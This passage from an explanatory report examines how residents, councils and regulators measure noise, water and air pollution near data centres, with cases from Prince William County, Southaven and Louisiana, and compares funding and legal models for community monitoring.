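Most noise rules use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which subtract part of the low-pitched sound because the ear is less sensitive to it. C-weighted decibels (dBC) keep nearly all of it. Quiet Communities' *Data Center Noise*, a guide from an American non-profit, lists the amounts A-weighting subtracts. The last column below shows how much sound a typical wooden house blocks with its windows slightly open, and comes from Nelson Acoustics' *Prince William County Noise Ordinance Update* (2025), a consultant's memo.

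| Frequency | A-weighting subtracts | C-weighting subtracts | House blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.5 Hz | 39 dB | 3 dB | 11 dB |
| 63 Hz | 26 dB | 1 dB | 15 dB |
| 125 Hz | 16 dB | 0 dB | 19 dB |
| 250 Hz | 9 dB | 0 dB | 21 dB |
| 500 Hz | 3 dB | 0 dB | 23 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 0 dB | 0 dB | 25 dB |

If a data centre's hum measures 68 dB at 125 Hz, about an octave below middle C, an A-weighted meter reads 52 dBA, which is under a night limit of 55 dBA. A C-weighted meter reads 68 dBC. Walls also block less of the hum than of higher-pitched sounds, so it stands out more indoors.

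A-weighting is still useful because nearly all the research linking noise to annoyance and poor sleep uses it. A group that recorded only dBC could not compare its results with that research. Bray and Dominici recommend reporting both dBA and dBC.

### Working out a fan's speed from its hum

Each time a fan blade passes a fixed point, it pushes out a pulse of air, and the pulses make a tone:

**Frequency = number of blades × revolutions per minute ÷ 60**

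Residents can find a hum's frequency with ordinary recording equipment, because a recorder that gets the loudness wrong still gets the pitch right. At the Atlas Power data centre near Williston, North Dakota, the operator had dismissed residents' sound-level readings as uncalibrated. Consultants found a 118 Hz tone in the sound of a news broadcast and used standard motor speeds to work out the likely source, a six-blade fan turning at 1,180 revolutions a minute (6 × 1,180 ÷ 60 = 118 Hz).

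Transformers can be mistaken for fans because in North America they hum at 120 Hz, with overtones at 240 and 360 Hz. To separate a 118 Hz fan from a transformer, the group needs a spectrum in steps of 1 Hz or finer, which takes a recording of at least a few seconds. A transformer's tones also stay at the same frequencies, while a fan's change with its speed. The 118 Hz fan would drop to 90 Hz at 900 revolutions a minute.

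Under a common screening rule from the German standard DIN 45680, the A-weighted figure is not enough to describe the noise if the dBC reading is about 20 or more above the dBA reading. But a smaller gap does not rule out a hum. A-weighting takes only about 17 dB off a tone at 118 Hz, so a pure fan hum at that pitch would never reach a gap of 20.

### Five grades of evidence

Bray and Dominici searched medical databases, court filings, council records and news archives for reported noise levels, then graded each by where it came from:

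1. Peer-reviewed studies that used calibrated Class 1 meters, the most accurate grade for field use, and published the full spectrum
2. Government, regulatory or legal records
3. Consultants' reports based on calibrated instruments
4. Journalists' reports of measurements
5. Uncalibrated readings by residents

None of the noise evidence reached the top grade. The grades describe a number's source more than its quality. A lawsuit's allegation counts as a legal record, so it ranks above a consultant's survey with calibrated meters. The best survey the researchers found is in the third grade. Microsoft commissioned it for a site near Sydney because the site's planning consent required one.

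Individual readings ranged from 39 to above 70 dBA. Bray and Dominici warn against treating that as the range of noise near data centres, because the readings differ in place, duration, instrument and type of average. In the Sydney survey, readings for one kind of generator were 75 to 77 dBA at one metre and 52 to 58 dBA at 20 to 60 metres. Readings at a single site, Southaven, also included both ends of the overall range.

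Sites enter the record mostly because someone complained, so the record cannot show whether most data centres are quiet or just unmeasured. The researchers also found no study of the health of people living with data centre noise. They infer a health risk from research on other low-frequency sound and call it a hypothesis.

### Great Oak, Virginia

Great Oak is a subdivision about 600 feet from a group of Amazon data centres in Prince William County. Residents have complained of a constant low hum since 2022, according to Potomac Local News' *Data center noise still shakes homes in Great Oak* (2025). InsideNoVa's *Cutting through the noise* (2022) reported that the chair of the county board ordered a review of the noise rules in July 2022. The rules allowed 60 dBA by day and 55 dBA by night, according to Nelson Acoustics.

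Reported noise levels reached 69.4 dBA one evening in 2022 and 65 dBA at night. Most of the widely quoted figures came from residents' meters, and there is little record of the meter settings or the background noise.

Amazon then refitted its fans, which the community estimates cost about $30 million. Levels fell from roughly 58–65 dBA to 48–55 dBA, a drop of about 10 dB, or a 90% cut in sound energy. Doubts about the meters matter less here, because a meter that always reads 3 dB too high has the same error before and after the refit. Amazon acted before the county had a clear official reading, so complaints and publicity probably influenced it more than enforcement did.

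The new noise levels were at or below the night limit, but the complaints continued. The fans still produced peaks between 70 and 130 Hz, and C-weighted readings averaged 60 to 63 dBC.

#### Separating the site from the background

County inspectors struggled to measure the site. The rules cover only the noise that a particular source adds, so an inspector measures the total sound, then the background without the source, and subtracts. Decibels do not subtract directly, so the inspector uses this formula:

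**Source = 10 × log₁₀(10^(total ÷ 10) − 10^)**

If the total is 56 dBA and the background is 50 dBA, the data centre contributes 54.7 dBA. The meter reading is over the 55 dBA limit, but the data centre's own noise is just within it. If the total is 3 dB or less above the background, the calculated contribution is too uncertain to use for enforcement.

The background sound level is hard to measure at Great Oak because the neighbourhood no longer has a quiet period without data centre noise, according to advisory group meeting notes published by Prince William County (2025). According to another set of notes from Prince William County (2025), a recent test had found the Amazon site in violation after a year of attempts to get a clear reading.

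#### From A-weighted to C-weighted limits

In March 2025, consultants told the board that the A-weighted scale did not deal effectively with low-frequency noise (Prince William County, 2025). In an August memo, Nelson Acoustics explained that the old limit allowed a constant 55 dBA. The day-night average adds 10 dB at night, and Nelson Acoustics also added 5 dB at weekends, which brings that level to 62. Allowing for low-frequency sound raises it to 65. The firm forecast that at 65, 25% of suburban residents would be highly annoyed in the long run, and 40% while the noise was new.

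The consultants proposed a separate limit for each octave band, a range of pitch over which the frequency doubles. Sound that just met all the night limits would total 43 dBA. The memo forecast that 10% of suburban residents would be highly annoyed at that level in the long run, and warned that "compliance does not equate to silence".

Dale Brown, who represented Great Oak's homeowners, wanted limits of 50 dBC by day and 45 by night, according to meeting notes from Prince William County (2025). The night limit was probably too low to enforce, because the consultants' median night-time readings at eight places in the county that data centres did not affect add up to about 52 dBC. The consultants' own night limits add up to about 60 dBC, close to what Great Oak's residents were hearing after the fan refit.

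NAIOP Northern Virginia, a trade group for commercial property developers, objected that the octave bands made measurement too complex. The Virginia Black Chamber of Commerce thought the decibel limits and penalties were inconsistent with those in neighbouring counties, and a water company feared that the rules would restrict its routine work. On 7 October 2025 the board disbanded the residents' advisory group. It then moved up a hearing on a different draft, by Supervisor Kenny Boddye, to 28 October, a week before the district that includes many of the affected homes could elect a new supervisor. InsideNoVa's *Prince William County supervisors expedite vote on data center noise rules* (2025) quotes a candidate as saying that the group's members had given more than 2,000 hours.

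The board passed Supervisor Boddye's version by 5 votes to 2. It sets C-weighted limits and keeps octave bands only as a tool for staff. In *Boddye’s Noise Ordinance Revisions Offer Balance and Accountability*, Boddye argues that the earlier draft had the strictest limits in the country and would have tied the county up in court. The consultants' comparison partly supports the claim about strictness. At 125 Hz their night limit was 50 dB, against 55 in nearby Warrenton and in Illinois, 56 in Oregon and 61 in New Jersey. But all of these places have octave-band limits, so there is precedent for such rules.

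A single C-weighted reading is simpler than octave bands and includes the hum, but it also includes the rumble of lorries and wind, which makes the background harder to subtract. With octave bands, an inspector could look only at the range where the fans are loudest.

The new rules took effect on 1 May 2026. Inspectors use Type 1 meters (roughly the American equivalent of Class 1) that record both weightings and narrower bands. According to Prince William County's *Steady Tonal Noise*, they aim to test within 48 to 72 hours of a complaint, and penalties start with civil fines that rise with repeated violations. The rules include a one-year evaluation. In October 2026 residents said industry had weakened the advisory group's recommendations, and asked for a 12-month pause on new applications, according to Potomac Local News' *Gainesville residents seek 12-month data center pause* (2026). Supervisors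 were due to discuss the ordinance again on 17 November, according to Potomac Local News' *Prince William supervisors Nov. 17 agenda* (2026).

Neighbouring Loudoun County chose not to regulate tonal noise. Its staff report warned that doing so "may place the County at a competitive disadvantage", according to a commentary in News From The States. In Sterling, a county supervisor saw readings of 51 to 53 dBA at the property line of a home near the Vantage data centre, which runs gas turbines continuously. The limit is 55 dBA, and the county has never cited the site, although neighbours report a hum and vibration. *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* (Freedman, 2026) reports that neighbours of a Microsoft data centre in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, have sued, alleging that a hard-to-measure hum is a nuisance and has reduced the value of their homes.

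### Disputed readings in Southaven

Residents near xAI's turbines in Southaven have recorded outdoor noise levels in the 70s. A class action filed in June 2026 alleges more than 70 dBA at the edge of residential properties. The mayor's readings ranged from 39 to 70 dBA, and a television station measured 42 to 65 in spot checks. After xAI took steps to reduce the noise, the mayor said the company was complying with the city's requests, but residents disagreed.

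A reading of 70 dBA represents more than a thousand times the sound energy of one at 39 dBA, but all of these readings could be accurate. Over open ground, sound from a single source falls by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. The number of turbines on site also more than doubled between January and June 2026, which would add about 3.5 dB if they were equally loud and all running.

Hills and weather also affect how loud a site is at a given spot. Buxton (2026), in *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center*, simulated a 100 Hz tone spreading from a site under construction in Beaver County, Pennsylvania. Slopes facing the site were much louder than distance alone would predict, and places behind a ridge were much quieter. At night, when the air near the ground is cooler than the air above it, sound bends down and can be 2 to 3 dB louder in places. The model assumes a sound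 source, so its levels mean little, but it shows why one reading cannot represent a neighbourhood.

To settle the dispute, the city and the residents would need to know which turbines were on and leave meters running at the same few homes for the same week, instead of relying on spot checks.

### Two phone readings in Ashburn

In tests they called preliminary, Ngata and colleagues used a free phone app from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) to compare noise in two neighbourhoods in Ashburn, Virginia. Afternoon readings averaged 22.3 dB two miles from a data centre and 28.0 dB at 200 feet. The researchers attributed the difference to the data centre.

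The numbers cannot carry that conclusion, as Santos Filho points out. The app's figure is a time-weighted average, which is designed for factory workers and spreads the noise over an eight-hour shift. A short measurement therefore comes out far below the true level:

**Time-weighted average = actual average + 10 × log₁₀(minutes measured ÷ 480)**

For a 15-minute measurement the correction is −15 dB, which would put the two neighbourhoods at about 37 and 43 dB. Those levels are more plausible than 22 dB, which is quieter than most bedrooms.

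The study does not say how long each measurement lasted, so even the difference between them is uncertain. If the phone ran for 15 minutes near the data centre and 4 minutes at the other site, two equally noisy streets would produce almost exactly the reported gap of 5.7 dB.

The homes at 200 feet may well be noisier, but the study compares only two places, so a busier road could also explain the difference. The study has no frequency analysis that would identify a fan, and NIOSH says the app is not meant for checking compliance. The experiment would have been much stronger with the plain average level, the duration, and several nights of simultaneous readings at more than one control site.

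### A protocol, and what residents can do alone

Bray and Dominici propose a field protocol that addresses the main defects they found. The last column shows roughly how much of it a residents' group could carry out without the operator or an acoustician.

| Part | What it requires | Can residents do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Meters beside the equipment, at the property line, at the nearest homes and at a background site | Yes, except beside the equipment |
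| Meters | Class 1, recording dBA, dBC and narrow bands, with a calibration check before and after that differs by no more than 0.5 dB | Yes, if they can hire or borrow the equipment |
| Tones | Spectra in steps of 1 Hz or finer | They can find the pitch, but an acoustician should judge how prominent it is |
| Weather and operations | Wind, temperature, humidity and cloud, plus the site's power use, cooling stage and generator tests | Weather only |
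| Exclusions | Rules set in advance for leaving out rain, wind above 5 metres a second, aircraft, traffic and animals, with every gap recorded | Yes |
| Duration | At least 72 hours, ideally five to seven days with a weekend | Yes, with a weatherproof meter |
| Indoor and outdoor pairs | One meter outside the house and one in a bedroom, in the corner and in the middle of the room | Yes, with two meters |
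| Background and modelling | A control site, periods with the plant switched off, and a sound model checked against readings | Control site only |

Residents have an advantage in measuring indoor noise because they decide who enters their homes and can leave a meter running at 2 a.m. Low-pitched sound can be much louder in the corner of a room than in the middle, so the meter's position affects the reading.

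Without an operator's help, the hardest part of measuring a data centre's noise is separating it from the background. Even Microsoft's consultants in Sydney could not isolate the plant's noise at the nearest homes, because the noise from traffic and other industry was too loud. If the plant can't be switched off, residents can estimate the background at a control site with similar roads. It is better to record for a week or more at the nearest homes before the data centre opens, because once it is running there may never be a period without its noise.

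Developers often offer a computer model at that stage. Bray and Dominici estimate that the realistic error of such models is 5 to 8 dB at people's homes, so a forecast of 52 dBA does not show that a site will meet a limit of 55 dBA. A council that accepts a forecast should also require measurements after the site opens, as the Sydney consent did. Prince William County staff told the advisory group in 2025 that the county had no legal power to require a model.

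A group that can afford only one meter should choose one that records both dBA and dBC, and put it in the same spot every time. If the group also logs when each hum starts and ends, the wind and the calibration checks, an acoustician could use the readings later.

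## Funding, control and legal standing

One household can buy and run a sound meter, but a network that also monitors wells and air, from before construction until the site is busy, needs years of funding. Whoever provides the money may want a say in the results. To judge any such scheme, it helps to ask who pays, who controls the data, and whether anyone has to act on a bad reading.

### Federal grants

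In November 2022 the EPA chose 132 community air-monitoring projects in 37 states to share $53.4 million, an average of about $400,000 each. Part of the money came from that year's Inflation Reduction Act. The Act, as quoted in *Green Healthy Homes Initiative Inc v EPA*, a court case over cancelled grants, listed community-led monitoring among its purposes, allowed grants of up to three years and let local non-profits apply. The grants paid residents' groups to take measurements but did not require anyone to act on the results.

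In 2025 the EPA marked 781 grants under the Act for termination, according to Eos' *EPA to Cancel Nearly 800 Environmental Justice Grants*. Only some of them paid for monitoring. In one termination letter, the agency said it would not support "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) or environmental justice initiatives, according to WHYY's *EPA grants for air pollution monitoring, cooling kits and A/C units*. Senate Democrats valued the cancelled grants at more than $1.5 billion and called the cancellations illegal. Non-profits, tribes and local governments sued, according to Earthjustice's *Nonprofits, Tribes and Local Governments Sue Trump Administration*. Congress then withdrew the money for future grants.

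The EPA cancelled the Louisiana Environmental Action Network's $500,000 grant to monitor the air in 27 communities after the group had installed monitors in four of them, according to Floodlight's *America’s air monitors are disappearing. So is your power to expose polluters*. In Birmingham, Alabama, the local group GASP lost a grant to train residents to use air monitors, according to Inside Climate News' *In One of the Nation’s Most Polluted Communities, Trump Terminates Funding*.

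Cancelling a grant partway through does more harm to monitoring than to work such as tree planting, where a half-finished project still has value. If a monitoring network shuts down before a data centre opens, it leaves baseline readings with nothing to compare them with. Even a full three-year grant may be too short for groundwater monitoring, because trends can take five to ten years to appear.

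### California's steering committees

Under a 2017 law known as AB 617, California's air board picks heavily polluted communities for extra attention. Floodlight reports that the state budgeted $1.4 billion between 2017 and 2025 to help these communities. Most of that money subsidises cleaner trucks, engines and industrial equipment, and a small part pays for monitoring.

In each chosen community, a steering committee of residents, businesses and officials works with the regional air agency on a monitoring plan, a plan to cut emissions, or both. The committee only advises. The agency's board and the state must approve the emissions plan, and the agency must then carry it out and report on progress every year. Smaller state grants let community groups buy and run their own sensors.

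Researchers at the University of California, Davis, evaluated the first year for the state. They found that the committees had given residents a real opportunity to take part, but that the air agencies still held most of the power. Some of the residents' main complaints concerned truck routes and land use, which cities and counties control. An air agency would likewise have no say over a data centre's zoning or water supply.

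In West Oakland, a neighbourhood beside a large port, a residents' organisation used data from mobile and fixed monitors to decide where the money should go. The American Lung Association says this measurably reduced pollution. California's rules on diesel trucks were also cutting pollution near ports at the time, so a fall in West Oakland's pollution does not by itself show how much the programme achieved.

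Foundation money leaves more control with residents. In Memphis, it supported a $250,000 monitoring network that a local group set up with outside researchers, who were together able to publish results that the health department disliked. But the department had no duty to respond beyond its ordinary public role, and foundations rarely commit to funding the same project for a decade.

### The Stillwater contract

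A company can also pay for the scrutiny of its own site. The Stillwater and East Boulder mines in Montana produce palladium and platinum near two trout rivers, where a main concern is nitrogen left over from explosives. In May 2000 three local groups signed a Good Neighbor Agreement with the mining company after a long dispute over its expansion. The contract is binding and passes to any new owner, as it did when the South African company Sibanye bought the business in 2017.

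The mining company pays for the groups' technical advisers. Committees with members from both sides review the readings, and residents can take their own samples. The contract sets trigger levels for pollution that are stricter than the legal limits. If a reading crosses one, the company has to investigate and respond, and either side can take a dispute to binding arbitration.

A contract can create the limit that Pennsylvania's stream monitors lacked. Suppose the law allows 10 milligrams of nitrate per litre and a contract sets a trigger of 2. A rise from 0.5 to 3 would be legal, but the company would have to find the cause. A data centre agreement could set a similar trigger for wells. If the water level in a neighbour's well fell 1.5 metres more than the level in a control well, the operator would have to cut its pumping or supply the household with water.

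The agreement has lasted more than 25 years, but most accounts of its success come from the parties to it. No published study appears to compare these rivers with those near a mine without such a contract. The groups also had unusual leverage because the company could not move the ore. A data centre developer can often choose another county before it starts building, although it will still need local approval for later expansions.

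### The watchdog at Ekati

Ekati, Canada's first diamond mine, opened in 1998 about 300 kilometres north-east of Yellowknife, on land that several Indigenous peoples use. Before it opened, the company and the federal and territorial governments signed an environmental agreement that created the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency. The mine's owner funds the agency. Indigenous organisations appoint four of its seven directors, and the company and the two governments jointly choose the other three.

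The agency's directors and staff examine the company's monitoring plans and results, publish their criticisms and recommend changes, but they mostly do not take their own samples. The company and the governments have to respond to the recommendations but can reject them, so the agency depends on publicity and on regulators willing to use its advice.

Governments used a similar model at two later diamond mines in the territory, Diavik and Snap Lake, which suggests that officials found it useful but doesn't show that it protected the water or the caribou. The model's weakness is that the developer funds it. Ekati's owner sought creditor protection in April 2020 and sold the mine the following year. A town that wants monitoring to survive a developer's bankruptcy needs the money in a separate account from the start.

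### Company-backed monitoring in Peru

Yanacocha, in northern Peru, was once South America's largest gold mine. In June 2000 a contractor's truck spilled about 150 kilograms of mercury along a road through several villages. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, owned part of the mine, and its complaints office set up talks between the company and residents. The talks led to an independent study of the water, which found that the mine had changed some streams but found no immediate danger to people who drank from them. Regular sampling followed, which residents could watch.

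This did not restore trust. In September 2004 thousands of people blocked the road to the mine for about two weeks to stop the company exploring a nearby mountain, Cerro Quilish, which they regarded as a source of their water. The company gave up the plan.

Joint sampling has since become common at Peruvian mines, and a 2008 government rule lists it among the ways that companies can involve the public. Typically the company pays, a laboratory takes the samples, and residents watch and sign the record. Critics say these schemes lack independence because the company often has the main say over which laboratory is used, where samples are taken and which pollutants are tested for. Residents can rule out a swapped sample by watching a technician fill the bottle, but they cannot tell from this whether the sampling point is upstream of the discharge.

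A fairly cheap remedy is for residents to choose some of the sampling points and send duplicate samples to another laboratory, with the bill paid by a fund that the company cannot control.

### A duty to act at refinery fences

Monitoring can also work without residents in charge. Since 2018 the EPA has required American oil refineries to measure benzene around their boundaries. The refinery pays, the method is fixed and the results are public. If the yearly average attributable to the refinery goes above a set level, the company has to find the cause and fix it. The number of refineries above that level fell by half within five years, according to a report cited by Floodlight from the Environmental Integrity Project, which campaigns for stricter rules. The comparison has no control group, but the duty to act is a plausible reason for the fall.

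| Scheme | Who pays | Who controls the data | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA community grants | Federal government, for up to three years | Mostly the community group | No |
| California's AB 617 | State | Air agency, with a residents' committee | Yes, once the state approves an emissions plan |
| Memphis sensor network | Foundation money | Local group and researchers | No |
| Stillwater | Mining company, under contract | Shared | Yes, above the trigger levels |
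| Ekati | Mining company, under an agreement with governments | Company collects, independent agency reviews | They must respond, but can refuse |
| Peruvian mines | Usually the company | Mostly the company | Varies |
| Refinery fences | Refinery, by law | Refinery collects, the EPA publishes | Yes, above a set level |

### What data centre agreements provide

Data centre agreements and rules from 2025 and 2026 mostly leave measurement to officials or the company. City staff in DeKalb read Meta's water meter, county inspectors in Prince William measure noise, and SpaceX's subsidiary accepted emissions monitoring at Southaven under an agreement with the state. Yorkville's contract includes fines for the developer if it uses too much water on any one day. Residents don't control the readings under any of these arrangements, but the arrangements do give someone the power to act, which few community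 networks have.

Memphis has the most money on offer. Under a city ordinance, 25% of the property tax from xAI's facilities, up to $100 million, will go to public projects in zip codes within five miles of two of the company's sites. According to Scientific American, the ordinance sets aside 1% for environmental work. If that means 1% of the fund, it would come to $1 million at the cap, which would pay for years of monitoring. But the money is for environmental work in general, so residents would have to persuade the city to spend it on monitoring and to let them control the results.

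An ordinance backs the funding, but Memphis never secured a binding agreement for xAI's postponed wastewater recycling plant, which is partly built. Finishing it would cost another $100 million, according to the director of Protect Our Aquifer. When council members pressed the city attorney, she acknowledged that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership".

An agreement over a new site could combine the Stillwater mine's trigger levels, arbitration and clause binding future owners with a board like the Ekati mine's, on which the affected communities appoint the majority. The council would need to require these terms before it grants the zoning.

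### What counts as evidence

Under US air law, an area's air quality and a single plant's conduct are separate matters. Only approved monitors count in deciding whether an area meets a national standard, so PurpleAir readings cannot be used for this, however well a group maintains its sensors.

The evidence rules for a single plant are looser. Companies used to argue that only the official test named in a regulation could prove they had broken an emission limit. Such tests can be months or years apart, and a company usually knows when one is coming. In 1990 Congress allowed courts to use "any credible evidence" when deciding how long a violation had lasted. The EPA's 1997 credible-evidence rule lets regulators, citizens and companies use other reliable information to show whether a plant met its limit, and bars states from excluding such information in their federally approved air plans.

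The evidence still has to be relevant to the permit's limit. At Colossus 1, the permit allows 2 parts per million of nitrogen oxides in the turbines' exhaust. A high reading on a porch half a mile away cannot show the concentration in the exhaust, because the gas has been diluted by air and mixed with traffic fumes. A maintenance log showing that the pollution controls were off for a week would be much stronger evidence. If the dispute is about whether an unpermitted turbine ran at all, a thermal photograph may be enough.

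The rule allows evidence to be admitted but does not settle how much weight it deserves. The other side can challenge the calibration, the gaps in the record and the expert who interprets it, so a quality assurance plan can matter as much to a court as to an agency.

A citizen suit under the Clean Air Act can target an ongoing or repeated violation. The plaintiffs must give 60 days' notice, as Formosa's opponents did under the Clean Water Act, and can recover their legal costs if they win. Any fines normally go to the federal treasury, although a judge can direct up to $100,000 to local projects that improve air quality. Residents who want compensation for a ruined well or lost sleep need a different kind of case, usually a nuisance claim under state law.

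Plaintiffs must also show that the pollution affects them personally, which lawyers call standing. A neighbour's sensor can help show this even if it could never prove a breach, because readings that rise when the wind blows from the plant support a resident's explanation for keeping their children indoors.

A citizen suit under the Clean Air Act can proceed without the government's agreement. Judge Debra Brown refused the Justice Department's request to end the NAACP's case over the Southaven turbines, writing that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments "decline to enforce the Clean Air Act", according to Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026).

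Communities can also put readings on the record before a site opens. An American agency that invites comments on an air permit generally has to respond to the significant ones, and a court can send the permit back if the agency ignores them. The American Lung Association recommends keeping quality-assured community data for this purpose. If a community filed a year of baseline readings before the comment deadline, the agency would have to explain any disagreement with them.

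### Louisiana's 2024 law

Louisiana was the first state to restrict the use of community air data. Its Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act covers any group that uses public or private money to measure pollution in outdoor air, even once. Companies that monitor their own plants are exempt. The full text appears in a court filing by the law's opponents, Bookbinder, Harrod and colleagues (2025), in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Their Combined Motion for Summary Judgment*. Its main provisions are:

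- A group that monitors in order to allege a violation must use methods that the EPA has approved.
- Groups may not use proprietary equipment or methods.
- Any release of data must explain its limits and uncertainties.
- Community data alone cannot prove that a plant broke a rule, even if the group followed every requirement.
- Neither the state's environment department nor anyone else may use data that fall short of the requirements to support a fine or an enforcement case.

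According to Bookbinder and colleagues, a group that breaks the law faces penalties of up to $32,500 a day, plus $1 million if it does so deliberately. The state's lawyers say the law governs only how the department uses data in its enforcement and leaves groups free to measure and publish. Their opponents cite a department report that described the law as setting standards for how outside groups monitor and explain their findings.

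The law's text supports the opponents on this point. Its section on releasing data has no exception for groups that only want to inform their neighbours, and its ban on using substandard data to allege violations applies to "any person". The state is right that the law leaves some room for community data, because the department may use them to review whether the air meets national standards and may then look for the source.

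Kimbrelle Kyereh, who lives a few hundred feet from chemical storage tanks in St. Rose, stopped taking air samples in her yard for a local group after the law passed. "I shut my mouth like they wanted me to," she said (Alexander, 2026, *Louisiana communities are left in the dark on toxic air*).

Neighbours of Meta's campus in Richland Parish are subject to the same law. They could install a PurpleAir sensor, but they might face penalties if they publicly claimed that its readings proved a violation. The law covers only air monitoring, so it does not apply to well loggers, sound meters or water tests.

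### The lawsuit and the other states

Six community groups sued in federal court in May 2025, according to *Rise St. James v. Burdette*, a case summary by Public Citizen, one of the organisations representing them. They argue that the law violates their rights to free speech and to petition the government, and that it conflicts with the Clean Air Act, which lets the EPA act on any information it has and reward people for tips. Before the law passed, the EPA's regional administrator, Earthea Nance, warned a legislator that it would conflict with federal law on which kinds of evidence count, Capital B reported. The Association for Advancing Participatory Sciences and the American Thoracic Society, which represents lung specialists, asked to file a brief supporting the groups.

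The state asked the court to dismiss the case, and the groups asked for a ruling in their favour without a trial. The court does not appear to have ruled on either request by early December 2026.

Kentucky followed in March 2025 with a law that limits the use of community data in official decisions but does not stop residents from sharing them, according to Truthout's *Environmental Justice Groups Sue Over Louisiana Law Censoring Air Pollution Data*. Bills failed in West Virginia in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

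Oil & Gas Watch's *Bills that target individuals right to monitor air pollution are popping up* reports that a House committee added Ohio's version of the limits on community data to the state budget bill in April 2025, and that the House removed it. The final budget restored it and ordered the repeal of a rule that let residents take legal action over air pollution that amounts to a nuisance. Environmental groups and residents sued, arguing that the Ohio constitution limits each bill to one subject. *Ohio legislature illegally tried to remove 50-year-old air pollution rule, judge rules* (Martinez-Smiley, 2026) reports that a county judge ruled for them on 14 October 2026. The ruling also struck down the limits on community data, according to Case Western Reserve University (2026), whose law clinic worked on the case. Because the challenge concerned how the legislature passed the provisions,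 lawmakers could try again with a separate bill.

### The case for data standards, and the reply

Supporters of these laws say a company should not face a fine because of an unreliable instrument. Tony Long of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce compared such a fine to being stopped for speeding based on an uncalibrated speed gun. The chemical company Chemours told Floodlight that it did not object to community monitoring, only to enforcement based on results that trained officials had not checked.

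The concern is reasonable, since uncorrected PurpleAir readings can suggest a breach that never happened.

Courts and agencies can already reject weak evidence, and defendants' lawyers have every reason to look for its flaws. The Environmental Law Institute's *Louisiana's Law Targets Community Air Monitoring* (2024) argues that the law deprives the public and agencies of potentially valuable information. Compliance also costs far more than most groups can afford. Louisiana's environment department says one official monitoring site costs $791,000, plus $150,000 to $200,000 a year to run.

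EPA rules let some plants report estimates of their emissions instead of measuring them. When the agency made certain industrial sites install temporary monitors, 97% turned out to have under-reported, according to a ProPublica investigation that Alexander cites. A law concerned only with accuracy would apply to companies as well as community groups.

One draft bill in West Virginia's legislature would have let regulators consider community data if the monitors met their manufacturers' requirements. Industry refused to support it. A Chemours official wrote in an email that the draft "essentially codifies what we are trying to prevent", Floodlight reported. The refusal does not settle whether accuracy was the real issue, because the draft was too lenient. A sensor can meet its manufacturer's requirements and still read 40% too high. A better standard, which nobody in industry appears to have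 proposed, would require a group to run its sensors beside a reference monitor, publish the error and keep the raw data.

Community readings are more useful for prompting an inspection than for supporting a fine. Laws in Louisiana and Kentucky mainly restrict the use of these readings in enforcement, but Louisiana's penalties can also discourage people from taking readings that would prompt an inspection.

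### A three-year budget for one site

The budget below covers a year of baseline readings, a year of construction and a year of operation. The air sensor price is for PurpleAir units, and the price of the well-measuring kit is based on the 700 Canadian dollars the Alberta network paid. The other prices are rough estimates for the United States in 2026, so a group should get its own quotes.

| Item | Quantity | Price each | Three-year cost |
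|---|---|---|---|
| Water-level loggers | 6: three wells near the site, a control well, one for air pressure, one spare | $500 | $3,000 |
| Kit for checking wells by hand | 1 | $500 | $500 |
| PurpleAir sensors | 12: six places, replaced once | $300 | $3,600 |
| Nitrogen dioxide tubes, with analysis | 96: eight places, four months a year | $25 | $2,400 |
| Class 1 sound meter, weatherproof | 1 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
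| Yearly calibration of the meter | 3 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Laboratory tests of well water | 36: four wells twice a year, plus a duplicate and a blank each time | $200 | $7,200 |
| Coordinator, one day a week | 3 years | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Hydrologist and acoustician | 100 hours | $150 | $15,000 |
| Insurance, travel, website | 3 years | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Reserve of 10% | | | $9,020 |
| **Total** | | | **$99,220** |

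The instruments, tubes and calibration cost $17,000, about a sixth of the total, while the coordinator and the experts account for 60%. Many groups instead spend more of their first grant on equipment than on people. The staff money is needed because somebody has to respond when a logger stops, arrange the comparison with an official monitor and keep the records that a lawyer will later ask for. If a volunteer does the coordinator's job, the total falls to about $50,000, but the work is more likely to stop when that person moves away.

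A group with less money should start with the baseline year, which costs about $37,000 excluding the reserve. Loggers can run for years on one battery, so they would keep collecting data from the wells even if the funding stopped. A site without turbines probably does not need the nitrogen dioxide tubes. A site that discharges into a stream needs two more loggers.

For comparison, a single official air monitoring site in Louisiana would cost $1.2 to $1.4 million over the same three years. The cancelled Louisiana grant came to about $18,500 for each of its 27 communities, which is little more than the instruments cost here.

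The sum is trivial for an operator. Anthropic, which makes the AI chatbot Claude, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing at the two Colossus sites, according to Scientific American. At that rate, SpaceX would receive the equivalent of the whole budget in about three and a half minutes. A council that makes a developer pay for monitoring should ask for all three years' money in advance, in an account held by an independent trustee. Otherwise the developer could stop paying after an unwelcome reading.
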